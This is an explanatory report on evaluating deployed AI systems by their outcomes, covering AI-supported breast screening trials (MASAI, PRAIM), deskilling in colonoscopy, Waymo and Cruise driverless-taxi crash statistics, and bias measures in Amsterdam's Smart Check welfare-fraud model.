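European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The second reading finds about one more cancer for every 2,300 women, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report. It also doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. MASAI tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. The procedure had five steps:

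1. A woman came to her regular screening at one of four sites in south-west Sweden. Once the radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image archive assigned her at random to the AI group or the control group. Neither she nor the radiographer knew which.
2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, had set the scale so that roughly a tenth of mammograms would get each score.
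3. If the score was between 1 and 9, one radiologist read the mammogram. If it was 10, two did, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
4. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images once unaided and then again with the program's marks on suspicious spots.
5. The program also flagged about the riskiest 1% of mammograms. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. The final decision was always a radiologist's.

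In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, again with the second seeing the first one's assessment. The program never analysed these images.

Higher scores still went with higher cancer rates when the AI was used in screening. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 7% had a score of 10, and they accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 mammograms with that score. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or one in about 5,000.

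Seeing the score is bound to influence radiologists, and Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to use that influence. They expected a low score to make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and a high score to make them look harder, which helps only if the score is usually right.

### Why finding more cancers is not enough

The number of cancers a screening method finds is only a proxy for the harm it prevents. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it raises the detection rate even though it leads to treatment that only harms her. Overdiagnosis is of greatest concern for in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue, especially low-grade ones.

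The number of cancers detected can be a misleading proxy, as an older generation of software shows. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which conventional computer-aided detection raised the number of in situ cancers found by 34%, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, with no matching rise in invasive cancers. The software also increased false alarms, and its use in screening could not be justified.

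The number of interval cancers is a closer measure of harm. These are cancers that screening did not detect and are diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Detecting an overdiagnosed cancer cannot lower this number, because that cancer would never have caused symptoms.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers, since others were too small to see at the time or had not begun to grow. When radiologists review the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30% of cases, so a reader who caught all of those would reduce interval cancers by about a quarter.

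### A test for "not much worse"

MASAI's main test was for non-inferiority, which means that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Most trials instead test whether the new method is better. A non-inferiority test makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, in this case less work for radiologists.

The researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results. Lång and colleagues set it at 20% more interval cancers than in the control group. The analysis then calculates the ratio of the two groups' interval-cancer rates and its 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. AI-supported reading passes if the whole range is below 1.2. A small trial with a ratio of 0.9 and a range from 0.5 to 1.6 would fail, because 60% more interval cancers would still be possible.

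Passing a non-inferiority test does not establish whether the new method is better. To show that AI reduces interval cancers, the whole confidence interval for the ratio would have to be below 1. Choosing the margin also involves a value judgement about how many extra missed cancers a given saving in work could justify.

### Workload, detection and missed cancers

The first report, published in 2023, was a safety check on 80,033 women. Lång and colleagues would have considered stopping the trial if the AI group's cancer detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. At 50 readings an hour, the difference is about 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

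The second report, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), covered detection in all 105,934 women. The third, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, in *The Lancet*), added data on interval cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
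| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, invasive | 270 | 217 |
| Of these, in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, and this time the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The number of false alarms hardly differed, because the AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers.

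The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a range from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test. The rates correspond to 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women in the control group and 155 in the AI group, but the data are consistent with anything from about 114 to 208 in the AI group. MASAI therefore gives good evidence that radiologists can do 44% fewer readings without a large increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces missed cancers. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12%. Even England's new trial is smaller, with nearly 700,000 women planned over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

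The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it depends largely on the number of cancers detected, which makes it weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the AI group had also had 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and overdiagnosis would also raise that number.

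Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI found them a year or two earlier, and some might never have caused illness. The next screening round should help to separate these explanations, because fewer cancers should remain to be found if AI had already found them early.

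The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is weak evidence, since a harmless cancer would probably also be small and confined to the breast. The grades are more informative. Hernström and colleagues report that about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, and that the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is most likely, did not increase. There were also fewer interval cancers larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), though numbers that small could differ by chance.

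### Where the result applies

All the radiologists worked at one unit in Malmö and used one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI product. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 cases a year. Less experienced readers might do worse when they read alone, or might rely too much on the AI's score. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether the program worked equally well across those groups. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to eliminate.

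MASAI has no result on deaths. Fewer interval cancers should mean fewer deaths, but the trial was too small to show a clear fall even in interval cancers, and breast cancer deaths are rarer and come years later.

### A larger German study with a weaker design

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany's national screening programme. PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI and far more varied, with 12 sites, five makes of mammography machine and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read each mammogram. The AI tagged clearly normal images and showed a warning if a radiologist passed one that it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while the recall rate stayed about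 the same.

Radiologists chose whether to open each mammogram in the software with AI, so the women were not randomised. The radiologists could also see the "normal" tag in their worklist before they chose. Some read the normal-looking cases with AI and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group and made the AI look worse than it was. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to the kinds of cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

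Before the statistical adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and ran several checks, which makes the adjustment credible, but readers still have to trust that they identified everything that influenced the radiologists' choices. MASAI, by contrast, assigned participants at random. Some PRAIM researchers also worked for Vara, which makes the AI.

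PRAIM also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis. Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, and in situ cancers made up about 0.6 of that increase. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues had no interval-cancer results yet and expected to need two to three years of follow-up to see whether the extra detections prevented any interval cancers.

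The radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The rejected warnings may have been false alarms or missed cancers, and only follow-up can show which.

Studies that run AI on stored images and calculate what would have happened provide even weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian example with 30,724 examinations and an AUC of 0.93. Using AI to decide which scans need a second reader could have avoided about 70% of human readings and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. No radiologist saw the AI scores, so the calculation doesn't account for how radiologists would have responded to them.

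### Using the score to choose who gets a better scan

A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, produced a much larger fall in missed cancers by using AI scores to select women for an MRI scan. The AI scored mammograms that radiologists had already cleared. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that the researchers invited the women with the highest 6.9% of scores and randomly assigned those who took part to either an MRI scan or no further test. The main outcome was any of the following within 27 months: an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes.

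That happened to 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). The trial had 1,315 participants, so if the groups were about equal in size, it happened to roughly three women with MRI and 17 without.

The trial randomly assigned MRI scans among women who all had high AI scores, so its result is strong evidence that MRI helps the women this program selects. It is less certain that the program selects women better than breast density, the usual criterion, does. The researchers point to a smaller benefit in DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, but DENSE studied a different population. In MASAI, radiologists could act only on what a mammogram shows, whereas MRI can reveal cancers that a mammogram does not.

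### Whether reliance on AI erodes skill

MASAI recruited for 20 months, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI over time. If they lose skill, the harm could appear years after a successful trial. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen.

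Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI for other patients. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

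The study was observational, and its critics offer other explanations for the drop in detection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear whether patients were chosen at random to be examined without AI. The patient groups also differed, but the later one included more men, who have adenomas more often. That should have raised detection, which makes the drop harder to dismiss.

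The drop also did not extend to the most dangerous growths. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about the study.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after, a difference well within chance. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did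 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for their group is uncertain.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit, such as waiting for the program's marks, better than a lasting loss of skill.

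Even a temporary effect could distort randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, a trial in which the same doctors treat both groups will exaggerate the benefit of AI. MASAI is open to this problem because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. There is little sign that it happened, since the control group's detection rate was 5.0 per 1,000 women, the same as the programme's rate when the researchers planned the trial.

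The first MASAI report also indicates roughly how much harm inattention could do while the AI is working. A single radiologist reads mammograms scored 1 to 7, without any marks from the AI. If radiologists had not looked at those mammograms at all, they would have missed six cancers among 40,000 women (0.15 per 1,000), about a tenth of the interval-cancer rate. The danger is greater if the program fails or a cyberattack takes it offline, because radiologists would have to read every mammogram unaided. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off.

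## Driverless taxis judged by their crash rates

When a driverless taxi injures someone, the harm is usually visible the same day, whereas the MASAI researchers had to wait two years to learn which cancers screening had missed. American rules also require the operator to report the injury. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. The evidence for the cars' safety is the number of injuries per mile, so this trustworthiness characteristic is measured almost directly by outcomes. Most of the dispute is about the comparison with human drivers.

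### Counting crashes per mile

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required operators of automated cars to report their crashes. Waymo sorts its reported crashes by severity and divides each count by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver. It compares these rates with a benchmark for human drivers, which it calculates from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, Waymo weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most.

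Both rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that drives 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

The latest figures from Waymo (2026), released on 24 September, cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts and ranges below are calculated from the published rates and reductions.

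| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's count | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

The ranges allow only for chance in Waymo's own counts. They do not allow for errors in the benchmark, which could be much larger.

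Almost half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and the benchmark predicts 404. The cars do least well in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. In most of the severe crashes of this type, the other driver runs into the automated car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by Jang (2026), estimates that driverless cars from all companies are struck about eight times as often as they strike another vehicle. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

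Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmarks, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The latest journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

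### Crashes that people never report

Waymo has to report every injury crash, but human drivers don't report all of theirs to the police. A federal estimate is that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.57 to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 82% lower than the corrected human rate and 74% lower than the uncorrected one. The estimate is national and may not fit these five cities, but no plausible error in it would eliminate the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo does not correct the human rates of serious-injury and airbag crashes for underreporting, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

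Whether Waymo's driverless taxis have more minor crashes than human drivers depends on how unreported crashes are treated. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, examined the years 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo's cars had 372 driverless crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 83% higher before any adjustment for human drivers' crashes that were not reported to police.

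But many of the 372 were minor bumps that a human driver would not have reported. Teoh and colleagues removed such crashes from Waymo's count and left the human figure unchanged. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and its company branding. Two of the three raters had to agree. This left 64 crashes, of which 25 were clear cases and 39 were marked "maybe". Waymo's rate fell to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Counting only the clear cases, it would be 88% below the human rate.

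Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement by looking for signs of police involvement in the crash reports. Across all companies, they found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of those they had called possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. Because the last group is by far the largest, these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that Teoh and colleagues counted. This suggests that their count was too low, although they concluded that it was, if anything, too high. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same pattern, about 83 of them involved the police, and its rate would be 59% lower than the human one. But the police may turn up more readily for a driverless car, so the true reduction could well be nearer to 68%.

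The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, with an interval of 68% to 89%. This is close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, although one method raises the human crash count and the other lowers Waymo's.

### Company figures and the choice of benchmark

Waymo chose the method, wrote the journal papers and publishes the results, but outsiders can largely check them. The crash reports are public, and Waymo lets anyone download the mileage and the list of crashes behind each figure. The IIHS study, which is independent, found a difference in the same direction and of roughly the same size.

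The IIHS study still depends on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions, because no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage and the operators write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions and compared the results with the fixed fields on the same forms. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's classification matched in only seven. In 18 of 241 injury crashes, the model classified the crash as one for which nobody would have called the police, and the description did not mention the injury recorded elsewhere on the form. These discrepancies are a greater problem for the IIHS method, which relies on the descriptions, than for Waymo's counts of injuries and airbag deployments, which come mainly from the fixed fields.

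The choice of human benchmark affects the results more than who wrote the study. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, without which its figure would be about 4.6. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since IIHS used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its taxis work. Waymo's benchmark is the better match for its driving, but the statement "90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco" doesn't show how much the result depends on that choice.

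A rough test combines the assumptions least favourable to Waymo. It removes none of Waymo's crashes, and it neither corrects the human rate for unreported crashes nor weights it by neighbourhood. On these assumptions, Waymo's latest injury rate of 0.67 is 55% below the IIHS human rate of 1.49. The periods and cities do not match exactly, but it is hard to construct an injury comparison in which Waymo comes out worse.

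Critics also object that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a service safe. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring how its cars affect safety on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. The second comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for whether their drivers were drunk, tired or distracted.

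The main benchmark does not adjust for time of day, which probably understates Waymo's advantage over human drivers, if it has any effect. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., according to the Waymo study *Do time of day and day of week matter*. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo's taxis do more of their driving at night, the benchmark crash rate is too low for the hours when they drive.

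Driverless taxis often crash with no one inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. The cars were empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted. Among the more severe crashes in Jang's data, someone was hurt in 44% of driverless crashes with people in the car, 14% of those with an empty car, and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. Waymo points out that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats cannot explain most of the drop in injury crashes.

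None of these comparisons covers snow, and they provide little evidence about freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

### Why deaths are still too rare to compare

Deaths are the most serious harm and the hardest to compare. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is 3. So after *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/*n*.

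The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to driverless cars in 2016. Crashes in the United States then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as humans would average three deaths over that distance and would pass the test one time in 20. A fleet ten times safer would pass about three times in four.

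Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated, but it does not publish a separate count of deaths and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Any number of its three crashes with serious injury or death, from none to all three, could have been fatal. The upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none were fatal and 2.9 if all three were.

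The choice of benchmark also affects how many miles are needed. RAND's figure counts deaths on all American roads, while the IIHS data count vehicles in fatal crashes on ordinary city streets. Human drivers had 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that driverless taxis do better. IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles. This is weak evidence, because human drivers would average only about one over that distance and would have none a third of the time.

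The miles driven so far are enough to establish a large reduction in injury crashes, and in serious injury crashes and deaths combined, but not in deaths alone. The data also pool several years of software versions. If an update introduced a rare but deadly fault, the fleet could drive tens of millions of miles before the fault showed up in the overall crash rate.

### What testing before release found and missed

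Developers cannot drive a car 275 million miles before releasing it, so they have to judge its safety in advance. They run the software through simulated traffic and stage dangerous situations on closed courses. They then write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Waymo's begins with the claim that its service poses no unreasonable risk. The company divides that claim into possible hazards, sets an acceptance criterion for each and assembles the evidence. It evaluates each new version of the software against such criteria.

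To study what crash counts cannot cover, Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging about deaths, but it is limited to crashes that people caused. A driverless car can also fail in ways that people rarely do, and a simulation will reveal such a failure only if somebody includes the situation in which it occurs.

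American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that some Waymo cars slowed or stopped and then drove on past the bus. The software went into service with this fault even though the situation is common and the rule is simple. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

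Waymo says it had corrected the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The inquiry is still open, and NHTSA has made no finding.

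The share of incidents that came after the software fix is hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden. Waymo's fleet has been driving more miles, and schools that know of a problem look for it, so the count could rise even if the fix helped. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, but incidents that nobody catches don't lead to citations. Comparing the rate of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the fix would show whether it helped.

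Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the violations do not raise its crash rate. In Rismani and colleagues' terms, they are a hazard that has not yet led to harm. A fleet can have a very low injury rate and still drive in a way that could eventually kill a child.

The other well-known failure did cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the taxi towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally safe, but here that safety feature injured her further because the software had misclassified the collision.

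California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company halted driverless operations everywhere. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Waymo's record is not evidence about other companies. Cruise released too little mileage data for IIHS to calculate its crash rate, so Teoh and colleagues could compare only the kinds of crash the two companies had. They judged that the driverless car was probably or possibly the main contributor in 9 of Cruise's 41 reportable driverless crashes and 10 of Waymo's 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

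### Whether more taxis mean more traffic

A lower crash rate per mile prevents injuries only if driverless miles replace more dangerous ones. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo responds that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, which it considers unrealistic.

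That calculation leaves out how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. If half the miles are empty, the service drives two miles for every passenger mile and has about 1.35 injury crashes per million passenger miles. If the same people had driven themselves, they would have had 3.77 per million miles at Waymo's benchmark rate. The service therefore reduces injury crashes if at least 36% of its passenger miles replace driving, ignoring any injuries on the buses or pavements that passengers would otherwise have used. The threshold is lower where the service replaces ordinary taxis, because they also drive around empty.

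With the IIHS human rate of 1.49, however, the threshold rises to about 90%. The choice of benchmark hardly affects the finding that Waymo's cars crash less per mile, but it could change the conclusion about whether the service as a whole prevents injuries. Teoh and colleagues also warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. They suggest that researchers compare the miles driven by robotaxis with those driven by human ride-hailing services.

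## Fairness in testing and in use in Amsterdam's welfare screening

Researchers who compare driverless taxis with human drivers argue about the benchmark but all want fewer injuries, whereas people disagree about what to count when they measure fairness. Amsterdam had to decide this when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city measured the model's bias on past cases, corrected it, and measured again once the model was screening live applications. Rotterdam and France's social security agency never tested their fraud models for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account by investigative journalists who examined Smart Check with the city's help.

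### How Smart Check picked applications

Amsterdam began designing its welfare screening system in 2019, the year a national scandal broke. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that the city wanted to show it could do better.

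In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to use a model to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

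Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from facts about an applicant, called features, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56.

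According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application warranted investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated, and an employee of another department made the decision. The bias figures count wrong flags, which may not all have led to investigations.

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Like Epic's first sepsis model, Smart Check learned to predict a professional's judgement, including any prejudice in it. The training data also covered only people already chosen for investigation. More than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the old process flagged about 7% of the people it covered.

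### Four measures of bias

In what follows, an application is "faulty" if caseworkers judged that it warranted investigation and "sound" if they judged that it did not. The original model produced these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | What it compares between groups | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 53.04% | 34.58% |
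| False discovery rate (FDR) | Share of flagged applications that are sound | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of sound applications that the model flags | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants whom the model flags wrongly | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Three of the measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the FDR shows the opposite, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

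Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that wrongful investigations cause the harm and that every group should bear an equal part of it. The city rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because staff need to check only the flagged applications. For the false positive rate, they also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were sound.

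But the false positive share can obscure how likely an applicant with a sound application is to be flagged. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one by this measure. The FPR counts only sound applications, and among those, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The first figure is lower because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications in the data were sound, so there were proportionally fewer that the model could wrongly flag.

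None of the four measures limits the total amount of harm. A model that wrongly flags 20% of each group is perfectly fair by the city's measure, while one that wrongly flags 4% of one group and 5% of the other is unfair, even though both groups would be much better off with the second model.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict between these measures follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group's applications that are faulty, and let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of faulty applications that the model flags. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N*. For every correct flag there are FDR / (1 − FDR) wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is

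TPR × *p* × *N* × FDR / (1 − FDR).

The group has (1 − *p*) × *N* sound applications. Dividing the wrong flags by that number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR.

Amsterdam's figures provide a check on the formula. Dividing the false positive share by the FPR gives the share of applications that are sound. For non-Dutch applicants, this is 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40%, so *p* is about 60%. For Dutch applicants, *p* is about 47%. Rates this high fit the past investigations used for training, not applicants in general. The model correctly flagged 35.36% of all non-Dutch applicants, so their TPR is 59%. The same calculation gives 44% for Dutch applicants. The formula then gives an FPR of 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants, which matches the table.

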